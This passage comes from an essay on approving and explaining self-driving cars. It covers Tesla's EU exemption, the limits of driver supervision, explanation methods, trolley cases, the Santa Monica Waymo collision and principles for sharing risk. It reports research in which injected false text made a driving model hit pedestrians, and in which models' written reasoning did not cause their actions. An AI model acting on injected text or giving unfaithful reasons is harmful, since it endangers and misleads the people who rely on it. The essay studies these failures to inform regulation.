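Europe requires approval before such a system goes on sale. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's on 10 April 2026 after more than 18 months of testing. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to take over immediately, and sensors check that they are watching the road. RDW argues that this strict monitoring makes the system safer than other driver assistance. It also says the European and American versions are not comparable, so the US investigations are only indirect evidence about European cars.

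The approval rests on Article 39 of an EU regulation, which allows exemptions for new technology. In its application, Tesla says that its network plans a path through "continuous probabilistic optimization, making it incompatible with traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations". This means the software looks for the path that scores best instead of following a written rule for each manoeuvre, but it doesn't imply reinforcement learning.

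Tesla reasonably objects to rules that prescribe how a car must carry out a manoeuvre. But a regulator can limit a car's speed or sideways acceleration regardless of how the software chose its path, and a runtime check can enforce the limit. Tesla has since lowered the maximum speed that its European drivers can select.

One of the five exemptions Tesla requested would let the car start a manoeuvre even if the monitoring system had just warned an inattentive driver. To support the request, Tesla reports that 2.5% of 513 million lane changes in North America followed such a warning within seven seconds. That is about 13 million lane changes, and it leaves out any inattention the camera missed. Tesla also found that over 90% of drivers in its European tests checked a mirror, window or screen before the car changed lanes, but those tests used engineering vehicles, not customers' cars.

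Governments have objected mainly to speeding. Tesla's "speed offset" let drivers tell the car to exceed the limit by a chosen margin. Sweden's transport administration recommended voting against EU approval unless Tesla removed the feature, according to TimesLIVE's *Sweden may oppose Tesla’s supervised self-driving tech in Europe over speeding concerns* (2026). Officials in Estonia and Denmark replied that the driver is responsible.

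That reply is weaker if the car gives the driver wrong information. In July, the Belgian safety group Johanna.be tested the system in 30 km/h zones around Brussels, where it averaged 44 km/h. Emirates 24|7's *Tesla FSD misreads speed limits, exceeds 30 km/h zones and overtakes cyclists* reports that it often displayed a limit of 50 km/h. The group also found that the car was cautious around pedestrians and cyclists and often gave way to them.

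Tesla changed the system twice in November, according to SicurAUTO.it's *TAD Tesla (ex FSD)* (2026). It first renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving and cut the maximum offset above the detected speed limit from 50% to 10%, which lowered the permitted speed in a 30 km/h zone from 45 to 33 km/h. It then added earlier attention warnings and required hands on the wheel above 130 km/h. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation, objects that UN rules forbid any such preset offset. It also wants drivers to keep their hands on the wheel whenever they are supervising. Italy, which recognised the Dutch approval on 19 November, already requires this.

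National experts may vote on EU-wide approval of Tesla's self-driving technology on 15 December 2026, after two meetings without a vote. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). Twelve countries now allow the system. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish* reports that Germany supports EU approval, while France opposes it in the system's present form. The European Commission has confirmed that approval is conditional on further safety changes, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* (2026).

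ETSC knows of no Article 39 proposal that the committee has rejected, so the committee will probably approve this one if it votes. A rejection would end the Dutch approval and the national approvals based on it within six months.

### Slow errors and fast ones

An attentive supervisor can correct errors that develop over several seconds. Speeding through a 30 km/h zone is one, if the supervisor knows the limit. Driving towards a closed freeway lane is another, because the signs and cones are visible well in advance.

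A supervising driver may be too slow to correct a sudden swerve. With a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², a car moves a metre to the side in about 0.8 seconds, which may be enough to hit a cyclist beside it. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react can't prevent this, however conscientious they are. For such decisions, a company should have to show that its policy and automatic checks are safe without relying on the driver.

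Defenders of supervised driving can answer that a machine with a supervising driver may still be safer than a person driving alone, because the machine reacts faster in most emergencies and the driver corrects some of the mistakes that develop more slowly. This is a good argument for permitting a supervised system if its overall crash record is better in a fair comparison. But the driver still can't guard against errors that happen too fast for a person to correct, and the crashes they cause are part of the fleet's record.

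Supervision also helps engineers gather evidence before a driverless launch. They can replay each takeover in simulation to see what the policy would have done without it. Without these replays, the crash record makes the policy look safer than it is, because it leaves out the crashes that supervisors prevented. If supervisors prevent nine out of ten crashes, a fleet with one crash in ten million miles would have had ten crashes over the same distance without them.

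The people who gather this evidence need better conditions than Uber's operator had. After Tempe, Uber put two people in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and installed cameras that alert both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. Private owners supervise their cars alone, and ETSC points out that they need no special training or licence to do so.

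## What an explanation of a split-second decision would be

When a car acts too fast for a supervisor to correct it, people can only ask why afterwards, and they don't always get an answer. A Waymo test driver in Phoenix missed more than 150 days of work after an unexplained braking event, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. In December 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into inappropriately hard braking by Cruise's cars, which ended in a recall.

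Suppose that a driverless car doing 50 km/h brakes hard for a plastic bag blowing across its lane. A van ten metres behind runs into the car, and the car's passenger injures her neck. If she asks why the car braked, she could mean any of four questions:

| Kind of explanation | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Record | What happened? | An object 40 cm wide entered the lane 25 metres ahead, and the car braked at 7 m/s². |
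| Internal cause | What in the network produced the braking? | Part of the network that usually responds to small animals responded to the bag. |
| Counterfactual | What would have changed the action? | Without the bag, the car would have driven on. |
| Justification | Was there a good reason to brake? | The object might have been a child, and that outweighed the danger from the van. |

Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. The record can be complete to the millisecond without revealing what the network responded to. The counterfactual shows that the bag mattered, but not whether the network misidentified it as an animal or would have reacted to any pale, moving shape. And braking was justified if a child was about to run out from behind a parked car, even though the car braked only because of the bag.

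Justification also depends on facts outside the network. Suppose that hitting a child is 100 times as bad as the injury that hard braking may cause, and that braking would certainly save the child. Braking is then the better choice if

probability of a child × 100 > probability that braking injures someone

On an empty road, where hard braking might injure someone once in 10,000 times, a one-in-a-million chance of a child is enough to justify braking. If the van behind raises the risk of injury to one in five, the chance of a child must exceed one in 500. Braking for the same bag can therefore be justified on the empty road but not in front of the van. A frozen policy need not make any such calculation, so a good justification for its behaviour may come entirely from the people who defend it.

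### Heat maps, danger estimates and decision trees

The most familiar method for explaining a network's decision is the saliency map, a heat map of the parts of an image that most influence the output. One way to make such a map is to blur a small patch of the image, measure how much the output changes, and repeat for every patch. For the braking car, the map would probably highlight the bag. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that such a map shows which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. In her example, a photograph of a dog produces almost the same map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute".

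Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested a common interpretation of saliency maps in Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. A trained agent's map highlighted the area around a gap in the bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim for such gaps. But when the researchers moved the gap, the highlighted area did not reliably move with it. They also found 46 published claims about agents' behaviour that relied on saliency maps, only three of which had further or more direct experimental support. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that researchers still use the maps mainly for exploration.

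The maps may not help people understand an agent either. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with one of four goals, such as eating dots or losing a life quickly. They asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from different kinds of explanation. Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

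| Explanation shown | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the rewards the agent expects | 34.9% |
| Description of its next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

Participants were often overconfident, and how well they thought they understood an explanation did not predict their accuracy. A regulator therefore shouldn't judge an explanation by whether people find it clear. The best method in this test showed people more of the agent's behaviour, but they were still wrong nearly half the time.

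The value network, which estimates future reward during training, is another source of information. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used theirs to draw danger maps by placing a simulated car at every point on a road and plotting the estimates. The estimates fell where the car took a bend too fast or stood in front of a moving vehicle. An engineer could compare the estimates with and without the bag. A much lower estimate with the bag would suggest that similar objects had often preceded penalties in training.

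However, the policy network chooses the action, not the value network. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues removed road users from a scene one at a time and found that the two networks sometimes responded to different ones. A car speeding towards a queue at a red light lowers the value estimate, but may not affect the action if the policy can do nothing about it. Similarly, the policy might brake for the bag even if the bag doesn't lower the value estimate.

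Researchers can also train a simpler policy to imitate the network and read that instead. A decision tree, for instance, is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) measures how well such a stand-in matches the original by its fidelity:

fidelity = states in which both choose the same action / all states tested

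A stand-in can have high average fidelity and still fail in every emergency. If the original brakes hard in one of every 10,000 decisions, a tree that never brakes hard can have a fidelity of 99.99%, but it would be wrong about the bag. Rudin adds that a stand-in can produce the same outputs from different features, so even perfect agreement on the tested cases does not show that it works the way the network does.

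### Replaying the scene without the bag

The most direct way to find out what would have changed the action is to replay the recorded sensor data through the same version of the software, confirm that it brakes again, and then change one thing at a time. If the car drives on when the bag is removed, the bag was necessary for the braking. Replacing the bag with a leaf, a ball or a cat shows how selective the policy is. Removing only the van shows whether the traffic behind affected the braking. If the car brakes equally hard with and without the van, its designers need to justify that behavior or fix it.

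The edits must look realistic and leave no trace of what was removed. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) removed objects from real camera images with a tool that also erases shadows and reflections. They then discarded scenes in which traces remained, such as the red glow of a removed car's tail-lights. Atrey and colleagues warn that blurring or masking pixels can create images that the real environment would never produce, and that the network may behave oddly on them.

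Replay can also miss a cause if there are two. Suppose the bag and a dark patch on the road would each have been enough to make the car brake. Removing only one changes nothing, so an investigator who tests them separately may wrongly rule out both. Testing combinations solves this, but the number of versions doubles with every feature added. The results also depend on who chooses the changes, usually the company.

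### Cars that state their reasons

Some recent driving models, which researchers call vision-language-action models, write a sentence about the scene, such as "slow down for the animal in the lane", before they produce a path. The sentence explains the braking only if its meaning affects the path, even though it looks like both a justification and an explanation of the internal cause.

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Uber by replacing the models' own text. The stated intentions of one model, ORION, matched its actions 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the scene. But when the researchers shuffled the words of a text that made ORION slow down, the resulting nonsense slowed it just as much. Repeating the word "depicts" slowed it nearly twice as much. ORION's text matched its driving mainly because both depended on the same images.

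In the same study, the meaning of the text did affect Alpamayo 1.5, a model from the chipmaker Nvidia. On an empty road, text about a car ahead made it travel 20 metres less in about six seconds. When the researchers inserted text calling the road clear despite a real obstacle, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, but it still stopped for a stationary car every time. Without the false text, it had stopped in all these situations. The model was driving in a simulator unlike its training data, so Nguyen and colleagues treat the size of these effects as an upper limit.

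Manalu and colleagues tested Alpamayo 1.5 on real recordings, which are closer to its training data, and found a weaker connection between its text and its path. Changing the meaning of the text moved the path at most a fifth as much as blanking the cameras did. In 155 scenes, the text described an upcoming move to the left or right, but the path ended on that side in only 71 of them. This count may exaggerate the mismatch, because some of the moves were slight and a bend in the road could hide them. Another model, AutoVLA, produced paths that matched the moves described in its text in 187 of 202 scenes from a different set of recordings, although the content of the text had little effect on the path.

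The connection between the written reasoning and the driving plan was especially weak for braking. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026), Cercola, Luo and colleagues placed a stopped vehicle eight metres ahead of Alpamayo 1.5 in a simulator. Turning that vehicle sideways raised the share of texts that called for a stop from 10% to 99%, but changed the planned distance by only 0.41 metres. The plan depended far more on the car's recent speed. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found a similar pattern in models trained for the purpose. Leaving out the reasoning barely changed their plans, while leaving out information about the car's motion and route made the plans much worse.

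Reinforcement learning can strengthen the connection between text and action or leave it weak, depending on the reward. Nguyen and colleagues found effects three to five times smaller in an earlier Alpamayo model, which lacked the later model's reinforcement learning to align the two. But Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, compared 200 pairs of answers from the Alpamayo family and found that reinforcement learning often improved the path even when the text stayed the same or got worse. They then rewarded a model for text that fitted both the scene and the action, which made its reasoning more consistent. They acknowledge that a model can still write consistent text while computing its path some other way.

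A closer connection between the text and the driving also means that mistakes in the text can affect what the car does. On a quiet suburban route in the simulator, Alpamayo 1.5 produced text about speed bumps and animals that were not there, and it got stuck in all four trials. If such a car brakes for a bag because its text says "animal", the explanation correctly gives the reason for braking, even though there is no animal.

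Long written reasoning is too slow for split-second decisions, and *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns that faster models trained on such reasoning may lose the link between reasoning and action. All these results come from research models, so they don't show how well a commercial robotaxi's explanations would match its behaviour.

### Explaining the safety check instead

Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, leave the policy unexplained and explain the shield that blocks its unsafe actions. They use three levels of explanation. In their example, a car four metres from an obstacle wants to keep its speed:

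1. A decision tree classifies the situation as critical, because the obstacle is between three and ten metres away. Some actions are therefore unsafe.
2. Another tree shows that only braking is allowed, because the distance is under five metres.
3. A diagram of what would follow shows that keeping the speed leaves two metres, after which even braking ends in a collision.

The decision trees reproduce the shield's classifications exactly, so they avoid the usual problem with stand-ins. They are also much smaller. For a simulated three-lane highway, the shield was a table with 232,216 entries, while the top-level tree had 57 nodes and the trees below it averaged about 45 nodes each. Rieder and colleagues have not yet tested whether people understand the trees.

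If the shield forced the car to brake for the bag, this method gives both the cause and the intended justification, because the rule that shows the danger is the one the shield acts on. The method can't explain why the perception software reported an obstacle or show whether the shield's model of the road was right. If the shield allowed the car to continue but the policy braked anyway, the trees show only that braking was permitted. The method is therefore better at explaining why a car did not do something dangerous than why it was needlessly cautious.

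### What engineers, courts and injured people need

One argument for requiring explanations is that engineers cannot reliably remove a fault without knowing its cause. For example, the two possible causes of Waymo's closed-lane incidents, poor recognition and wrong priorities, need different repairs. A company that doesn't know the cause can keep its cars off the affected roads but can rarely make a targeted repair.

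Cercola and colleagues show how examining a network's internal values can help explain its failures. In simulated scenes with an obstacle in the lane, 58% of Alpamayo 1.5's planned paths ran into it. A simple detector could tell almost perfectly from the network's internal values whether an obstacle was present, so the model had detected it. The researchers then supplied the obstacle's exact position and steered the path away from it while the model was generating it. Collisions in the plans fell to 14.5% without any retraining. This showed that the model could plan a safe stop, but that detecting the obstacle had too little influence on the path it planned. Engineers need this kind of evidence, along with records and replays, far more than they need a verbal explanation from the car.

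Courts need explanations to assign fault. In the case of the bag, a court would have to decide whether the braking caused the injury and whether a careful driver would have braked. The record and replays help with the first question, and the second requires a justification. A court can usually judge a human driver without knowing what happened in the driver's brain, so it shouldn't normally need to know the internal cause of a network's decision either, unless the law requires proof of a particular defect. Access to the data, the software version and the simulator matters more, because the company holds all three. If only the company chooses what to change in a replay, it may never test whether the car ignored the van. The passenger's expert should be able to choose some of the changes.

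The third argument is that injured people are owed reasons, even if an explanation would not prevent another accident or decide a lawsuit. *“Just” accuracy?* similarly argues that procedural fairness demands explainability when AI helps to allocate medical resources. The comparison with traffic is imperfect, because a hospital that refuses a patient a scarce treatment has made a decision about that patient and has had time to give reasons, whereas nobody decided anything about the injured passenger in the instant before the car braked.

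The company either decided beforehand how readily its cars should brake and how much the traffic behind them should matter, or left this to training without checking the result. It owes the passenger an honest record and a justification of those choices, or an admission that it has none. A heat map of the bag would help her little. A fluent explanation from the car could be worse than none if it had no connection to what caused the braking, because she might believe a made-up reason.

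### Rudin's case and London's reply

Rudin would rather avoid the problem by using models that people can understand directly. Her argument has three main steps:

1. A separate explanation of an opaque model cannot match it perfectly. If it did, the explanation could replace the model.
2. In high-stakes decisions, an explanation that is sometimes wrong can mislead the people who rely on it.
3. An interpretable model can often do the job equally well, so people should use one.

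The argument depends mostly on the third step. Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information, but a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts about as well. In a project to predict failures in New York's power grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results helped far more, because it let researchers find errors in the data and false assumptions.

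These cases involve tables of meaningful facts rather than camera images. Rudin concedes that interpretability is harder to define in computer vision, but thinks some forms are possible there without losing accuracy. Her argument is therefore strongest for the part of a driving system that receives positions and speeds and decides whether to brake. A readable rule for that part could show how the distance to the van affects braking. But the rule would still depend on an opaque network to detect the bag, and nobody has shown that a fully readable planner can match the best learned ones in city traffic.

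The philosopher Alex John London replies that demonstrated reliability can matter more than explanation. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked. *Putting explainable AI in context* quotes his conclusion that "careful empirical validation of an intervention’s practical merits is the most important task". In traffic, this means that if we rejected a system with far fewer injuries for one that is easier to understand but more dangerous, more people would be injured for the sake of an explanation. Critics answer that a model which has learned only correlations may fail without warning and make patients trust their doctors less.

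The results for Alpamayo 1.5 support part of each position. On recorded real drives, only 2.5% of its plans ran into an obstacle, because human drivers rarely leave a car heading straight for one. That good score hid the fault that appeared in the simulated scenes. London could fairly answer that better testing exposed it, since the researchers found the collisions by designing harder scenes. But they learned why the plans failed and how to improve them only by studying the network's internals. London's emphasis on measured results seems right for deciding whether a system may drive at all, provided that the tests include rare dangers. After a system fails, though, engineers can't work out what to repair from its good record.

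### Would a human driver's account be better?

A human driver who brakes for a bag in half a second has no time to weigh the van against the chance of a child. If he later says he thought the bag was a dog, he may be remembering a real impression or sincerely making up a reason that fits what he did. Psychologists know that people confidently give reasons for choices that had other causes. ORION's text has a similar weakness, because it fits the action but its meaning didn't cause the action. Requiring machines to give true accounts of their fastest reactions would therefore hold them to a standard that people can't meet.

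The usual reply is that people can still question, blame and teach a human driver. An investigator can ask him whether he was tired, looked in the mirror or noticed the van, and check some of his answers against other evidence. He may feel responsible, apologise and leave more room next time. None of this requires him to understand his reflexes accurately.

An investigator can in some ways test a frozen policy more thoroughly than a human driver, by running the same second a thousand times with different bags, vans and distances. A driver can't be put back in that second with his memory erased. The comparison is less clear for teaching, because a software update reaches every car but may fix only the cases its engineers had in mind. Blaming a driver has no counterpart for a policy, which cannot regret the passenger's injury or owe her an apology. Her complaint has to go to the people who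 decided how hard the car should brake with a van close behind.

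## Who bears the risk: emergencies, everyday trade-offs and consent

A company that decides how readily its cars brake also decides who is more likely to get hurt. Philosophers usually discuss such decisions using a more dramatic example, in which a driverless car can continue and kill five pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. They call this a trolley case, after Philippa Foot's 1967 puzzle about the driver of a runaway tram, who can let it kill five workers or steer it onto a track where it will kill one.

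### Do trolley cases help?

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defines a trolley case as one in which the car has exactly two options, the outcome of each is known in advance, each affects at least two people, and neither is good for everyone.

Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, doubts that a car can still choose its victim once a crash has become unavoidable. If the car's systems have failed, it has no choice. If it is going slowly enough to choose, driving into a wall may injure the passenger but probably won't kill them, so the choice is no longer between two equal harms. At a speed that would kill the passenger, the car may not have enough control left to choose. He doesn't rely on the more obvious objection that cars will hardly ever face such a choice, because even rare situations will occur eventually and the car will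 have to do something.

Real decisions also involve uncertainty. Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that reasoning about risks differs in kind from reasoning about known outcomes. A car's software can only estimate where people will be and how well the brakes will grip, so its prediction that a crash will kill five people cannot be certain.

Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, raises a difficulty specific to reinforcement learning. A learned policy makes a long series of decisions, and it would have to practise trolley cases hundreds or thousands of times to learn a response. Its designers would first have to decide which response earns the reward, so they cannot use training to find out whom the car should hit. Roff thinks designers make far more important moral choices when they decide how to weigh competing goals, long before any emergency.

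Keeling answers with an analogy from physics. No real gas fits the ideal gas law, which assumes particles that take up no space, but the law still helps to predict how real gases behave. A trolley case similarly simplifies a situation to show which features matter morally. In one of his examples, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A car can brake and let the motorcyclist hit the crowd, or accelerate into him, which kills him but saves the crowd. Keeling thinks braking is permissible. If he is right, it matters whether the car kills someone or fails to prevent a death, as well as how many people die.

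He accepts that real cars face uncertainty, and relies on standard decision theory to deal with it. For each action, one multiplies the value u of every possible outcome by its probability p and adds up the results:

p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + p₃u₃ + …

The best action is the one with the highest total. Trolley cases help people decide what belongs in u, such as harm, fairness or responsibility. Keeling concedes that these cases cannot serve as instructions for the car, because learned policies do not follow explicit rules and each person's chance of survival will not be available to the car.

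This is a good defence of trolley cases as a way to test principles, but the principles may not be precise enough to use. Suppose that braking leaves a 40% chance of killing a pedestrian, while swerving would save her but create a 10% chance of killing a cyclist in the next lane. Swerving minimises expected deaths. *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Lawlor, 2021) argues that a car should not swerve if this puts others at risk, even if one should divert the tram in the original puzzle. But if the cyclist's risk were one in a million, refusing to swerve would seem absurd. A trolley case can support the idea that redirecting danger is worse than failing to remove it, but it can't show how large a difference in risk would justify redirecting the danger anyway. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) still describes the value of comparing car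 accidents to trolley cases as controversial among philosophers.

### The Santa Monica collision

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near her elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The car had dropped off a passenger in front of the school and was driving away empty. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran into the road between it and the large SUV ahead. The Waymo, which was doing 17 mph, braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

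Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) gives the impact speed as under 6 mph. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

Waymo does not name the model, but it is probably the one described in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022). That model estimates how quickly drivers respond if they are looking at the road when the danger appears. The comparison covers only reactions, so the hypothetical driver is already travelling at 17 mph when the girl runs out.

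Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, objects that a careful driver would have adjusted to the risk before seeing the child. It is not unusual for a child to appear between vehicles outside a school at drop-off time. He tells Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

Waymo's figures suggest that driving slightly slower would have been enough to avoid hitting the girl. For equally hard braking over the same distance, the square of the speed falls by the same amount. The car slowed from 17 to 6 mph, so the square fell by 17² − 6² = 253. A car starting at √253, or about 15.9 mph, would therefore have stopped just before reaching her.

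The modelled human would also have avoided hitting her if driving more slowly. If both drivers brake at 7 m/s², the impact speeds of 6 mph for the Waymo and 14 mph for the human imply that the human starts braking about 0.3 seconds later. If the Waymo took 0.3 seconds to react, a human driving at about 13 mph could have stopped in time. The Waymo had no passenger, and driving 200 metres at 13 mph instead of 17 takes about eight seconds longer.

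These calculations assume that the girl would have run out at the same distance from the car, and they rely on Waymo's figures. The NTSB confirms the 17 mph but gives no impact speed. Missy Cummings, whom Axios also interviewed, wants Waymo to release its video, which could show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

It is also unclear whether the car had broken a speed limit. It hit the girl in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. Newton (2026), in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, thinks it had probably been speeding moments earlier. However, the car could have left the slower zone at 15 mph and accelerated gently, at about 0.7 m/s², to reach 17 mph when it braked. The speed limit had risen by 10 mph only about 40 feet before the collision, although the danger to children was much the same.

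NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time. Reuters mentioned the investigation in November without reporting an outcome, and the NTSB's preliminary account does not name a probable cause. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that, according to federal records, this was the second time a Waymo had made contact with a child.

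The collision supports the critics of trolley cases. In the last second, braking hard was clearly right. The car had no passenger to protect and did not have to choose between two people. The harder choice was how fast to pass the queue, and engineers and training had largely settled that before the car set out.

Keeling could reply that someone still has to decide how much delay to accept to protect a child, and that a simplified case can help. Most people would think it wrong to knowingly run over a child to save a thousand passengers eight seconds each. But a fleet that passes schools slightly too fast may make a similar exchange over many thousands of trips, without anyone knowing in advance which child will be hit. Trolley cases make this exchange easier to see, but they don't settle whether it becomes acceptable when the harm is a small risk to many children instead of a certain injury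 to one.

### How everyday driving divides risk

Himmelreich wants ethicists to study ordinary situations such as approaching a crossing with poor visibility. A fleet's software applies the same choice everywhere, so it can affect the total number of injuries much more than one person's driving style does.

Suppose a driverless car catches up with a cyclist on a two-lane road with oncoming traffic. The table gives invented risks for four possible responses, in serious injuries per 100 million encounters.

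| Choice | Passenger | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close to the cyclist | 1 | 7 | 1 | 9 |
| Move halfway into the oncoming lane | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| Pull out late, pass fast and cut back in | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Wait behind the cyclist | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Passing close is the safest way to overtake overall, but the cyclist bears most of the risk. Moving out transfers some of it to the passenger and the oncoming driver. Waiting is safest of all, but it delays the passenger, while most of the safety benefit goes to the cyclist. If waiting takes 15 seconds longer than passing close, it adds about 417,000 hours over 100 million encounters and prevents seven serious injuries, which is about 60,000 hours, or nearly seven years, for each injury prevented.

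A company's cars can have such an exchange rate even if nobody wrote it down. It can result from a reward function that counts both progress and collisions, or from the habits of the drivers the policy imitates. Those habits can be unfair. Himmelreich cites research showing that human drivers yield differently to pedestrians depending on their age, race and income. A policy trained on recordings of these drivers may learn to do the same without anyone intending it.

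Legal damages can have a similar effect. In the United States, damages for a death depend partly on the income the victim's dependants lose. A company that set its crash penalties according to expected payouts would therefore have an incentive to make its cars drive more carefully in rich areas than in poor ones. Himmelreich presents this as a danger in the legal framework, not as something companies are known to do. A regulator could check for it by comparing the cars' speeds and passing distances on similar streets in different neighbourhoods.

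### Principles for sharing risk

The most familiar principle is to minimise total expected harm. Among the three ways of overtaking in the example, it favours passing close, with nine injuries in total. The principle gives everyone's injuries equal weight but ignores who suffers them. It can also penalise people for being careful, because if a helmet makes serious injury less likely, a policy that minimises harm may pass closer to cyclists who wear one.

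Another principle, maximin, protects the person who is worst off. Keeling describes a maximin algorithm proposed by the philosopher Derek Leben. For each possible action, the algorithm finds the lowest chance of survival that anyone would have, then picks the action for which that chance is highest. In the overtaking example, the maximin choice is to move halfway into the oncoming lane, because nobody's risk then exceeds four. The weakness of maximin is that it can greatly increase everyone else's risk to reduce the highest risk only slightly.

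Following a principle of equal risk would mean choosing the fast overtake, because everyone then has a risk of five. But that is worse for all three people than moving halfway out. It would even mean choosing the fast overtake over waiting, where the risks are far lower but not quite equal. Equal treatment makes more sense as a ban on giving some people less protection for bad reasons, such as their income.

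The German government's ethics commission on automated driving published a set of rules in 2017. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan quote the first two in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*: the main purpose of automated driving is to make all road users safer, and a state may license it only if it promises to reduce harm. For unavoidable accidents, the commission forbids distinguishing between people by personal features such as age or sex, and forbids offsetting victims against one another, though it allows general programming that reduces the number of injuries. It also forbids people who take part in creating a traffic risk from sacrificing people who do not.

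These rules would bar a car from steering onto the pavement and sacrificing a bystander to save its passenger. They give much less guidance about overtaking the cyclist, since every way of doing so is lawful and none sacrifices a particular person. The best approach may be to combine principles by limiting the risk that a car may impose on any one person and then minimising total harm within that limit. With a limit of four in the example, the car could move halfway out or wait. Someone would still have to set the limit and decide how much delay is reasonable.

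Himmelreich considers this a political decision, because people disagree deeply about such principles and have to share the same roads. Keeling agrees that a solution needs broad acceptance but denies that acceptance is enough, since a majority could choose an immoral rule. Both points count against leaving the choice to companies. Himmelreich cites a study in which most people were unwilling to use a car that followed the ethics they preferred. A company that competes for paying passengers has a reason to favour them over cyclists.

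### Training a policy to count everyone's risk

Researchers have tried to put such principles directly into reinforcement learning. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained a policy to earn as much reward as possible for ordinary driving while keeping a separate measure of risk below a limit:

maximise J(π), subject to D(π) ≤ η

J is the average return, as before. D adds up the risk costs over a drive, with later costs counting for less, and η (eta) is the limit. The reward alone would be a poor moral guide, since it penalizes leaving the road as heavily as hitting a pedestrian.

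The risk to each person is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. Harm rises with the change in speed that the collision causes, which depends on the masses of both parties. If a car of 2,000 kg hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, at a relative speed of 10 m/s, the formula gives:

cyclist: 2,000/2,090 × 10 = 9.6 m/s

car: 90/2,090 × 10 = 0.4 m/s

Li and Okhrin then calculate a penalty for a planned path from the average risk to everyone involved, the average difference between their risks, and the worst harm anyone might suffer. Engineers choose how much weight each quantity gets. The third ignores probability, so an extremely unlikely fatal collision can count as much as a likely one.

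Li and Okhrin compared the policy with a "selfish" version that counted only the risk to its own car and a standard version that had no risk term. They trained the policies in a simulator on 1,300 scenarios from Waymo's public recordings and tested them on 75 others. The table gives the average risk scores, using the strictest risk limit for the two versions that had one.

| Version | Risk to the car itself | Risk to others |
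|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Counting everyone | 0.029 | 0.071 |

The policy that counted everyone's risk did best on both measures. In one scenario, it stayed behind a cyclist on a two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic, while the standard policy tried to squeeze past. But the selfish policy achieved about nine-tenths of the reduction in risk to others. When a car avoids collisions to reduce its own risk, it also protects the people it might have hit, so most of the benefit came from accounting for collision risk at all.

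The benefit of counting other people's risk also depended on the training method. Li and Okhrin tested two simpler versions of their system, one without memory of past observations and one without extra practice in rare, risky moments. In five of six comparisons, these versions put others at higher risk when trained to count everyone's risk than when trained to count only their own. A company can therefore write an ethical formula and still get a policy that protects others less well, so regulators should judge the policy's behaviour rather than the formula.

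The results come only from simulation, and the scores are estimates from the same kind of risk formula used in training, not counts of injuries. The policy received accurate information about the people and vehicles around it, so little in its training would have taught it to slow down for a child it could not see, which was the main issue in Santa Monica. To teach it to do so, the risk formula would have to include people who might be hidden behind a queue of cars, and someone would have to estimate how often such people run into the road.

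### Exposing people who never agreed

Even a policy that shares risk fairly exposes people who were never asked. A passenger chooses to get into a robotaxi, but the girl in Santa Monica did not choose to meet one. This suggests an argument against deployment:

1. Nobody may expose another person to a risk of death without that person's consent.
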